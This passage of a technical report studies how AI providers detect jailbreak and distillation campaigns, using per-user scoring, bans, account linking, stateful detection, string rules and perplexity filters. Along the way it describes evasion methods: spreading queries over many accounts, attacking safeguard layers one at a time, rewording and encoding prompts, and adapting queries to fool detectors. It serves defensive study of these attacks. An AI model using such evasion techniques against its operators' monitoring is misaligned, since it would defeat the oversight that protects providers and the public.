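Brown and colleagues report each detector's AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

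The two detectors were Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model (a model that runs beside the main one to check its traffic), and Llama 3, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters.

| Detector | What it judges | AUC on split-up tasks | AUC on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One prompt | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | One prompt | 0.76 | 0.89 |
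| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | A user's 30 most suspicious prompts | 0.79 | no figure |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | 0.71 | no figure |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's 30 most suspicious prompts | 0.86 | no figure |

Fine-tuning the detector (training it further on examples of the task) helped a lot, but the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts that the attacks had produced. A real operator facing a new attack would not have those examples and would do worse. The test was also harder on the defence than ordinary use would be, because its harmless prompts came from WMDP questions on the same hazardous subjects, which most users of a service don't ask about.

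The fine-tuned Llama Guard scored all of a user's prompts and kept the 30 with the worst scores. One of the two models then read those 30 together and labelled the user harmful or benign. The smaller model gained little from this, while the larger one improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at finding a common purpose in the prompts. Each check requires one extra model call and storage for up to 30 prompts.

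A simpler version kept only the most recent prompts, so the attacker could push the harmful ones out with filler. Keeping the most suspicious prompts prevents that, but filler still significantly increased false positives for every classifier tested. If 1% of a user's 400 prompts are harmful, at most four of the 30 places in the record hold harmful prompts, and the other prompts look like an ordinary user's. The detector then has to flag users on very little evidence, and some of them will be legitimate.

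An AUC of 0.86 is also much too low for automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and honest users followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 21% of attackers at a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 attackers among a million users, the operator would ban about 21 attackers and 10,000 honest users. It makes more sense to use the detector to choose which accounts to examine more closely.

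### What a rejection costs the attacker

Even an imperfect counter makes failure expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong cost when they counted an attack's total queries. A query that the system flags can cost the attacker an account, while an unflagged one costs next to nothing. They propose this measure instead:

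cost = total queries × cost of a query + flagged queries × cost of a flag

Suppose a new account costs $5 to set up, the operator closes an account at its sixth rejection, and each call costs 9 cents, as it did for random variation on GPT-4o. Each rejection then costs the attacker about 83 cents in account setup. A run of 42 calls with half of them rejected costs $3.78 in calls and $17.50 in accounts. An operator can raise the account cost, the larger of the two, by making new accounts harder to get, for example by verifying payment details.

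Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers, including one that detects indecent pictures. In the existing attacks they measured, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. They then designed versions that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. One cut the flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones, which is a worthwhile trade for the attacker. Another cut them by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. An attacker would want that only if being flagged were about 1,000 times as bad as making a query, and a daily query limit would make it unworkable.

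These ratios are not a reliable guide for language models, where the attacks work differently, but the same method of counting applies. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting flagged queries alongside total queries, but the comparison of eleven jailbreak attacks reports only the number of calls. An operator's own red team can record both to learn which attacks a rejection threshold could stop.

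### What a rejection should reveal

Every rejection also gives the attacker's program some information. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that layered safeguards that had stopped ordinary attacks could fail against an attacker who worked on one layer at a time. Such an attack is easier when the attacker knows which layer blocked a prompt. At the time of their tests, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed the layer in its response, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

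Their main advice is to make all rejections look alike, whether a filter or the model produced them. For instance, when a filter blocks a prompt, the operator can have the main model write the refusal. Response times can also reveal which layer rejected a prompt, because a rejection from the first filter arrives sooner. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running blocked prompts through every remaining stage, which also shows the operator what the later layers would have decided. If the filters block 0.5% of honest requests, this adds at most about 0.5% to the model's workload from honest requests.

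They also advise against giving outsiders access to the safeguard models, through either open-weight releases or a separate moderation API, because attackers could practise on them. Giving access to close relatives of those models carries the same risk. Training the safeguards on private data should make them less similar to any substitute an attacker can obtain.

Uniform rejections are less helpful to honest users, who can't tell whether to reword the question or complain about a faulty filter. The operator can reduce this problem by logging the true reason internally, so support staff can look it up after a complaint. It can also send warnings about the account as a whole some time after the event, perhaps an hour later, so that a person knows to stop but a program can learn little from the warning.

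### From a warning to a ban

Since most flags may be false, the first response should be one that an honest user can easily live with.

| Response | Effect on a campaign | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Little, though it may stop a curious person | Brief annoyance |
| Slower service | Fewer tries per day | Waiting |
| Stricter filter | More of the attempts fail | More wrongly blocked prompts |
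| Human review | None until the reviewer decides | A stranger reads the prompts |
| Ban | The attacker needs another account | Loss of the service and perhaps of work |

A delay of 20 seconds per reply stretches 1,000 calls to five and a half hours, but only if the program has to send them one at a time. The operator therefore also has to limit simultaneous requests.

Stricter filters reject more legitimate prompts, and if those rejections raise an honest user's score, the user may never get back below the threshold. To avoid this, the operator can keep scoring the account by what the normal filter would have rejected.

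Human review is the most limited of these responses. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 600 false flags takes 100 hours of staff time, while reviewing the 45,000 from clustered retries would take 7,500. The threshold for human review therefore has to be much higher than the threshold for a warning. Bans need the strongest evidence and a way to appeal.

### What providers run today

Microsoft and Anthropic, like OpenAI, let business customers send an identifier for each end user. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* asks customers to hash the identifiers (scramble them so they don't expose names or addresses). It also asks customers to warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators. Without identifiers, the provider counts all violations against the customer. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company bases warnings to API customers on thresholds across their entire account.

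OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes two tracks for GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. A week gives a legitimate business time to find the offending user, but a program that makes 1,000 calls a day could make 7,000 in that time.

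For an individual end user, OpenAI may first hold back the reply while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock identifiers, so a mistaken block can seriously harm the user. The customer also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts on its service. OpenAI says these restrictions currently apply to risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity, so customers shouldn't assume that the same system tracks other kinds of jailbreaking.

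Microsoft offers its cloud customers a dashboard of potentially abusive users. According to Microsoft, it shows each user's abuse score from 0 to 1, the trend in that score, and the number and share of abusive requests by category. The customer has to send user identifiers and supply a database for the results. Microsoft advises customers to check the findings against other signals before throttling or suspending anyone. This is sound advice, because the dashboard's statistics on blocked requests include self-harm, the category that the psychiatric notes triggered.

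Microsoft also monitors customers for recurring abuse. When its software detects signs of it, the company may review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, first with automated tools that include language models and then, if necessary, with employees. Some customers have permission to opt out of human review, but Microsoft may still limit their access if automated review finds severe or recurring abuse.

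Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company's classifiers can trigger "response steering", which changes how Claude interprets and answers certain prompts. Repeated violations can lead to a ban. Banned users can appeal, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review.

None of this documentation reports how many campaigns the tracking has stopped or how much it lowers an attack's success rate. OpenAI's documentation gives no figures on the tracking's effect, and Microsoft's doesn't say how accurate the abuse score is. Anthropic publishes the most. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million the company reported for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of ban, including bans of accounts created in unsupported countries,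 so they don't show how many of the users were attempting jailbreaks.

Appeals give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, since there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and some wrongly banned users probably left without appealing. The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

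## Finding a campaign spread over many accounts

A ban stops an attacker only if it's hard to get another account. Rate limits, query budgets and rejection counts apply to one account at a time, so someone with 100 accounts has 100 times the allowance and can spread the rejections until no single account looks unusual. The operator can make accounts harder to get, or link accounts and judge their traffic together. Large services do some of both but publish little about how well it works, and both measures cause problems for honest users.

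### What 660,000 queries would cost on ordinary accounts

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that got past two of the strongest classifiers in use. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Human testers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and produced one fully successful attack. The institute withheld parts of the method. It says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

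The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, so it tested the classifiers alone. It did not test whether the attack would succeed against a service that bans accounts.

At 1,000 queries a day, 660,000 queries take 660 days on one account but less than seven on 100 accounts. A query budget is therefore a serious obstacle only if the attacker can't get those 100 accounts. Bans raise the number needed:

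accounts needed = queries × share flagged ÷ flags allowed per account

As an illustration, if the filters flag half the queries and the operator bans an account at its 50th flag, each account lasts about 100 queries and the attack needs 6,600 accounts. At the $5 per account assumed in the earlier example, the accounts would cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the filters flagged only 10% of the queries, the attack would need 1,320 accounts. If they flagged half but the operator banned each account at its sixth flag, it would need 55,000.

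A campaign might not attract attention even if it leads to thousands of bans. An attacker running 100 accounts at a time would lose about 1,000 a day to bans for a week. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 average about 63,000 a day, so this campaign would add less than 2%. To find it, someone has to notice that the 1,000 accounts banned each day are connected.

UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring. It argues that the attack is a general method, so one patch can't fix the problem, and that better classifiers may not be enough either. A classifier that judges one interaction at a time can't detect that the same campaign has already sent half a million related queries. The institute counts banning an account for repeated flags as a simple form of batch-level monitoring.

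Anthropic and OpenAI saw the results before publication. The institute says that both companies have developed measures against this attack and that it is working with them on further tests. It doesn't describe the measures or report how well they work, so outsiders can't tell whether they would catch the same attack spread over thousands of accounts.

### Account networks that already exist

Some attackers can get 6,600 accounts. The best evidence of this comes from distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

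Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell it through their own accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned with new ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later campaigns in more detail. Dividing the reported exchanges by the reported accounts gives a rough idea of what a limit on each account would have seen:

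| Company that Anthropic holds responsible | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day, at the peak | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A budget of 1,000 calls a day would barely have affected the average account in any row, with the possible exception of Zhipu's. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If the 273 accounts made all of them, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. Even where the average was below the limit, some of the busiest accounts would probably have reached it.

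In the largest campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, according to Anthropic. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an attacker may be able to rent part of an account network instead of building one.

Most distillation requests are for help with tasks such as coding, which a safety filter has no reason to block, so a jailbreak campaign on the same network should produce more rejections. But in one of Anthropic's cases, a distillation campaign looked much like a jailbreak campaign. A lab sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting reasoning that Claude doesn't normally show. The vast majority failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

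The attributions are Anthropic's own, but the US government makes similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo of 23 April. Lawfare quotes the memo as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used alongside jailbreaking. Three US security agencies followed with a joint advisory on 8 September, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The government may have relied partly on the companies' evidence, so its accusations aren't necessarily independent confirmation.

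### Making accounts harder to get

The easiest requirement to add is a valid payment method. It stops people who open free accounts by script, but the proxy services that Anthropic describes pay with stolen or virtual cards and also use API keys stolen from real customers. In one criminal case, an attacker used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. An operator that finds a stolen key should cancel it and warn the customer, since banning the account would punish the victim.

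Identity checks go further because a person has far fewer passports than email addresses. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* shows how much can depend on them. The AI safety organisation wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, so its view of the models is out of date, but its arithmetic still holds. Suppose that a biological weapons project needs 100 harmful queries and that monitoring catches each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the user at least once is

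1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This works only if the first detection ends the whole project. If the user sends one query from each of 100 unconnected accounts, the operator will catch about five of them, but the other 95 or so will get answers. With one account per verified person, the user would on average be caught on about the 20th query, so a poor detector can be enough when a ban applies to the person. Redwood's calculation also assumes that detections are independent, which is too optimistic if the attacker finds a kind of query that the monitor consistently misses.

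Redwood would require these checks only for a separate service that can answer advanced biology questions. It would also charge perhaps five times the usual price for that service, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the monitoring. Redwood doesn't think software work can be separated this way, because the main model will be capable of cybercrime anyway. It suggests estimating the total damage from cybercrime misuse and requiring identification if the damage passes a threshold.

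Vetted access adds a judgement about why the person needs the model. Anthropic now argues that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It cites cases in which researchers in state-supported programmes redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Its biology classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and that judging intent also requires information about the account and the institution.

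But attackers also target programmes with easier access. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most commonly came through its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. An operator that gives security researchers a more permissive model has to check them more carefully than ordinary customers, or attackers will apply as researchers.

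### Linking accounts by payment, timing and infrastructure

Accounts in one network often share features that are hard to vary. Anthropic's investigators found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. They attributed the campaigns partly by comparing network addresses, request metadata (details that accompany a request, such as the software that sent it) and other signs of common infrastructure. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognise as one campaign because they were of several types.

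Linking accounts matters most when each one stays below the threshold. Suppose 200 accounts each send 200 requests and collect four rejections. The earlier threshold of six rejections in 200 requests flags none of them. At the earlier rejection rate of 0.5%, about 2% of honest users would have at least four rejections by chance, so four is not remarkable for a single account. But the group has 800 rejections in total, while 200 honest accounts would be expected to have about 200, give or take about 14. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, even if honest rejections came in bursts of three.

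The operator has to group accounts without looking at their rejections. Among a million honest users, about 19,000 have four or more rejections by chance, so anyone who searches for such accounts can easily collect 200 and mistake them for a campaign. If the operator instead groups 200 accounts because they share a payment method and were all created in the same hour, their rejections are separate evidence of whether they belong to a campaign.

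Not every user on a shared network is part of the campaign. One proxy service with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made detection harder. Legitimate groups also share infrastructure. A school, for example, may create 200 accounts in an hour and pay for them with one card. When the evidence linking accounts is weak, an operator could lower the group's combined query budget or ask for identification, and reserve bans for groups with several independent links and clear evidence of misuse.

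Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole operation at once. This takes longer than banning each account when it appears, and the campaign can continue in the meantime. But banning accounts one at a time shows the attacker which ones have been discovered.

### Comparing queries across accounts

An operator can also link accounts by what they send. Researchers first developed this approach, called stateful detection, for image classifiers. They wanted to detect attacks in which a program makes many small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it, which can take tens of thousands of very similar queries.

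*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) traces the development of these defences. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed converting each image into a shorter numerical form and looking for queries from the same account that were too similar. The original system kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could avoid detection by using several accounts.

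Blacklight, a later system, removed that weakness by comparing every query with a store shared by all accounts. Comparing full images directly would take too long, because even 10 million queries a day make about 50 trillion pairs. Blacklight divides each image into pieces, hashes each piece into a short code, and keeps a sample of the codes as a fingerprint. If a new image's fingerprint overlaps heavily with an earlier one, the system flags the new image, even if the two came from different accounts.

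In 2023 an adaptive attack called OARS could evade such defences by adjusting its queries to the detector so that they were different enough to pass. A defender can flag looser matches, but this also flags more queries from honest users. Lee and colleagues also point out that fingerprints only approximate similarity, so two images can be close in the sense that matters and still have different fingerprints.

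Their proposal accepts looser matches and adds a second check. The first stage groups similar queries using fingerprints that contain secret randomness, which makes them harder for an attacker to predict. The second stage examines the classifier's confidence on the queries in each group, in the order they arrived. A program that learns from each answer produces a sequence in which later values depend on earlier ones, which the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, can detect. The researchers expect no such dependence in the confidence values for frames from a security camera, even though the frames may look almost identical.

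They compared the method with Blacklight on five attacks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The averages were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries found | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries found | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned by Lee and colleagues | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
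| Two-stage method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

It usually identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues define the false alarm rate for this test as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which would be much higher with a realistic base rate of attacks. Their definition of the detection rate may be misworded, because taken literally it would make each pair of detection and false alarm rates add up to 100%, and they don't. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, the method flagged none of 300 harmless sequences, although a test of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 1%.

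#### What carries over to text

The shared store carries over best, because a service that searches for related prompts across all accounts can still find a campaign after it moves to new accounts. In an example from Anthropic, a prompt looks like an ordinary request for data analysis, and the pattern becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

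The security camera problem also arises with language models. A company that sorts 20,000 customer emails sends the same instructions 20,000 times, so similarity alone would flag it. The second stage suggests a way to distinguish such a company from an attacker. The operator's safety classifier can score every prompt in a group. If a program is learning from the replies, the scores should tend to drift, while the scores for customer emails should rise and fall without a pattern. Lee and colleagues tested only images, so this is a reasonable experiment for an operator to run on its own logs, but it is not yet a basis for automatic bans. The test also relies on the order of the prompts, which is less clear when a campaign sends many attempts at once.

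Similarity is less useful for detecting jailbreaks than for detecting attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier usually has to stay close to the original picture to be useful, but a jailbreak can be almost completely reworded and still make the same request. Hashes of short pieces of text would miss a complete rewording, while a comparison based on meaning would also group thousands of students with the same homework question. The choice of filter depends on the structural similarity between jailbreak templates, which falls between these extremes.

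Some attacks are also too short for this kind of detection. ReNeLLM averaged about four target calls per harmful request in the earlier comparison, so it could finish long before a detector had 20 related queries. Batch-level monitoring works better against the institute's attack, which used hundreds of thousands of queries, or against an attacker who sends a long list of requests.

### Catching a campaign before it finishes

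Finding a network of accounts in last month's logs helps the operator improve its defences, but the attacker may already have a universal jailbreak, which remains usable after those accounts are gone.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from published reports that existing batch-level defences probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. They consider real-time detection an important open problem, both for distillation and for jailbreak searches like the institute's. Using multiple accounts in different locations makes it hard to recognise related queries as they arrive.

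The evidence from Anthropic is slightly more encouraging. Anthropic says it found the campaign by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, while it was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the campaign involved over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came before the discovery. Finding the campaign also didn't immediately stop it, since Anthropic watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. In September Anthropic said it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign, but it gave no figures for how quickly it does this.

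Speed matters because a campaign on 100 accounts, each sending 1,000 queries a day, sends about 4,200 queries an hour. An hourly check could interrupt the institute's attack after less than 1% of its queries if it recognised the group straight away, while a weekly check would come too late. An operator can measure its detection speed by giving its red team 100 ordinary accounts, leaving the usual bans in force, and recording how many queries the team sends before anyone connects two of the accounts.

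A single provider may see only part of a campaign's traffic. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US agencies' advisory describes companies spreading requests across accounts, models and platforms, including cloud providers and third-party services that offer many models. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. A network address or payment pattern may help another provider find the same network of accounts, but an address that now belongs to somebody else will lead it to the wrong person.

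### The privacy and access costs

Linking accounts requires the operator to keep records about everyone, because it doesn't know in advance who belongs to a campaign. Some business customers pay for agreements under which the provider doesn't store their prompts. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers avoided its controls. It argues that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention, though a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to disagree.

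Storing fingerprints instead of prompts reduces the harm from a leak, particularly if the operator deletes the fingerprints after a few weeks and keeps the key that generates them secret. The fingerprints still aren't anonymous, because anyone with the key can check whether a user sent a particular sentence.

Human review intrudes more on users' privacy. Redwood Research considers having people examine the most suspicious 0.1% of biology queries. If those were spread evenly among users, someone who sent 1,000 biology queries would have a 63% chance of a stranger reading at least one. In practice, most would come from people who work with dangerous subjects. Redwood suggests removing some personal details before review, but also thinks providers should tell users that queries to powerful models aren't private. It concedes that privacy concerns might rule out this kind of monitoring on a provider's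 main service.

Investigators also see information about people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and that the traffic included live passwords and company documents. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

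Identity checks exclude people who have no suitable documents or can't safely attach their name to a question, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. They also create a collection of passport scans that is a target for thieves. Anthropic limits these harms by requiring verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, but it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer whose connection looks like a proxy has to hand over identification or lose the service.

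## Choosing between string matching and shape detection

An operator can examine what an account sends even without knowing who is behind it. An attacker with a good set of fixed templates needs too few calls to exhaust a query budget, and sometimes too few to trigger a rejection counter, but a text filter that recognises the template can stop the attack on the first call. The filter can look for the words themselves or for the structure around them.

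### How a string rule works

A string rule compares characters, so capitals or doubled spaces could get past it if the filter didn't first normalise the text (convert it to a standard form). The filter copies the prompt, then turns styled and full-width letters into plain ones, removes invisible characters, lowercases capitals, and reduces each run of spaces and punctuation to a single space. It may also replace letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Some of these steps damage legitimate text. For example, Persian spelling uses an invisible character, and a table that turns zeros into the letter o will also turn 100 into "1oo". The rules should therefore run on the copy, while the model gets the original.

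The simplest rule is an entry in a phrase list. Standard search algorithms look for thousands of phrases in one pass through the text, so a long list is hardly slower than a short one. A regular expression describes a pattern with gaps. For example, `teaches \w+ about` matches "teaches", any one word, then "about". With some regular expression engines, a badly written pattern can take minutes on certain prompts, so operators should choose an engine that guarantees a running time proportional to the length of the text.

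YARA, a rule language that malware analysts use, lets a rule combine several strings under a condition, such as any three of five phrases in a prompt of under 2,000 characters. Vigil, an open-source detector, applies YARA rules to prompts. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) compared Vigil with two other detectors on attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, and judged Vigil the best choice where false positives have to be minimal. Vigil also uses a trained classifier and a similarity search, so its YARA rules can account for only part of this result.

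String rules run quickly, take little compute, and can be read by anyone on the team. An engineer who finds a new jailbreak template can block it within ten minutes, because writing a rule takes one example and no training. If a customer complains about a wrongly blocked request, the engineer can find the rule that matched in the log and remove it.

A string-matching rule fails when the characters change. A language model can paraphrase a template in seconds, and the result may contain none of the listed phrases. Translation has the same effect, since a model that understands fifty languages will follow a prompt in any of them, while most phrase lists cover one or two. Re-encoding the text in another notation also removes the phrases the rule matches. A filter can decode common notations and check the result, but only the ones its developers included. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails,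 treats this dependence on known patterns as an inherent limit of rule-based filters.

In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 hand-written regular expressions reached 99.2% precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) but caught only 14.1% of the attacks. These were prompt injections, so the figures for jailbreaks may differ. Precision also falls when attacks are rarer. If half the prompts in the test were attacks, the false positive rate was about 0.11%, and at the earlier base rate of 1 attack in 10,000 prompts, only about 1% of the alarms would be real. Before a new rule blocks anything, the operator should run it silently over a day of ordinary traffic and check what it flags.

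### What shape detection measures

One sign of an attack is text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, the sum runs over all of them, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example scored with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, but the misspelled "This film is goodd" has 1,045.

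A filter that scores the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short strange passage inside a long readable one. For example, a prompt with 190 tokens at a perplexity of 30 and 20 tokens at a perplexity of 5,000 has an overall perplexity of only about 49. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches, often of 10 tokens, and flagging the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

Encoded text can be detected with less computation. Before a model reads a prompt, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, and common strings get their own token. Plain English therefore produces fairly long tokens, while encoded text breaks into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token as a filter. In its example, which uses GPT-4o's tokeniser, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per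 token. After a simple letter substitution, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokeniser was 2.92. The service already has to tokenise every prompt, so the check adds almost no computation.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings, and got over 99% accuracy for every encoding on all four tokenisers. They chose the thresholds on the same data, which inflates the result. For each tokeniser, the accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that most of the errors were the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, the false positive rate was between 0.4% and 1.2%. The measure is unreliable on Chinese and Arabic, so the researchers use a second tokeniser to set such text aside. They didn't test attackers who adjust their text to the threshold. Plenty of encoded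 text is also harmless, because developers routinely paste in keys, file contents and error logs.

Some attacks put a long invented conversation inside a single prompt. A filter can detect these by counting the lines that begin with alternating speaker labels, regardless of the speakers' names or what they discuss. But the same pattern appears in call-centre transcripts, play scripts and the sets of worked examples that many developers send with every request.

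The most useful signal against fixed templates is a stable frame around a replaceable request. An operator with two captured copies can line them up. The words that stay the same are the frame, and the words that change mark the slots. The filter then masks the slots, replacing whatever fills them with placeholders, and splits the text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. To compare a new prompt with the stored frame, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of sequences:

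J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of sequences the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0.

### One template in four versions

Take a harmless template that asks for a children's story:

- **Original:** "Write a bedtime story in which Anna teaches Ben about volcanoes, and end it with a short quiz."
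- **New names and topic:** "Write a bedtime story in which Priya teaches Omar about glaciers, and end it with a short quiz."
- **Altered spelling:** "Write a bedtyme storie in which Anna teaches Ben about volcanoes, and end it with a short kwiz."
- **Rewritten frame:** "Tell my children a tale before they sleep where Anna explains volcanoes to Ben, then test them with a few questions."

The exact rule matches the whole original sentence after normalisation. The regular expression is `write a bedtime story in which \w+ teaches \w+ about .+ and end it with a short quiz`. The masked-template match replaces the names and the topic with placeholders and flags prompts with a similarity of at least 0.5.

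| Version | Exact rule | Regular expression | Masked-template match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Caught | Caught | Caught (1.00) |
| New names and topic | Missed | Caught | Caught (1.00) |
| Altered spelling | Missed | Missed | Caught (0.52) |
| Rewritten frame | Missed | Missed | Missed (0.00) |

The masked original has 18 words, which form 16 three-word sequences. Changing the names and topic makes no difference after masking. Without masking, the two versions would share only 9 of 23 sequences, a similarity of 0.39, and the filter would miss the copy. With masking, the three misspelt words change five of the 16 sequences, so the versions share 11 of 21, a similarity of 0.52. One more misspelling, in "teaches", would lower the similarity to 0.33.

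The results are much the same for longer frames if the misspellings are spread evenly. If every tenth word is misspelt, about 30% of the sequences no longer match and the similarity is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 0.54. If every fifth word is misspelt, the similarity falls to 0.25, but the text is then unusual enough for a perplexity filter to flag.

A looser string rule can also catch misspelled prompts. A YARA-style rule that requires any two of "bedtime story", "teaches", "end it with" and "short quiz" would catch the third version. It would also flag a request to write about a man who teaches chess and end it with a joke.

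Jaccard similarity can miss a stored frame in a long prompt. If the frame's 16 sequences appear in a prompt with 160 others, the similarity is only 16 ÷ 176, or 0.09, even though the whole frame is there. The operator can instead divide the number of shared sequences by the number in the stored frame, which gives 1.00. This works only if the frame is long and distinctive enough that ordinary prompts don't contain most of it by accident.

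### What became of the perplexity filters

In 2023, the best-known automated attacks appended an unreadable string to the prompt, and perplexity filters worked very well against them. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored 1,407 such prompts with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was about 1,000. An ordinary sentence with a typo, such as "This film is goodd", would exceed that threshold. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

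Because the attacks were long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. In testing, it caught 355 of the 359 working machine-generated prompts and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

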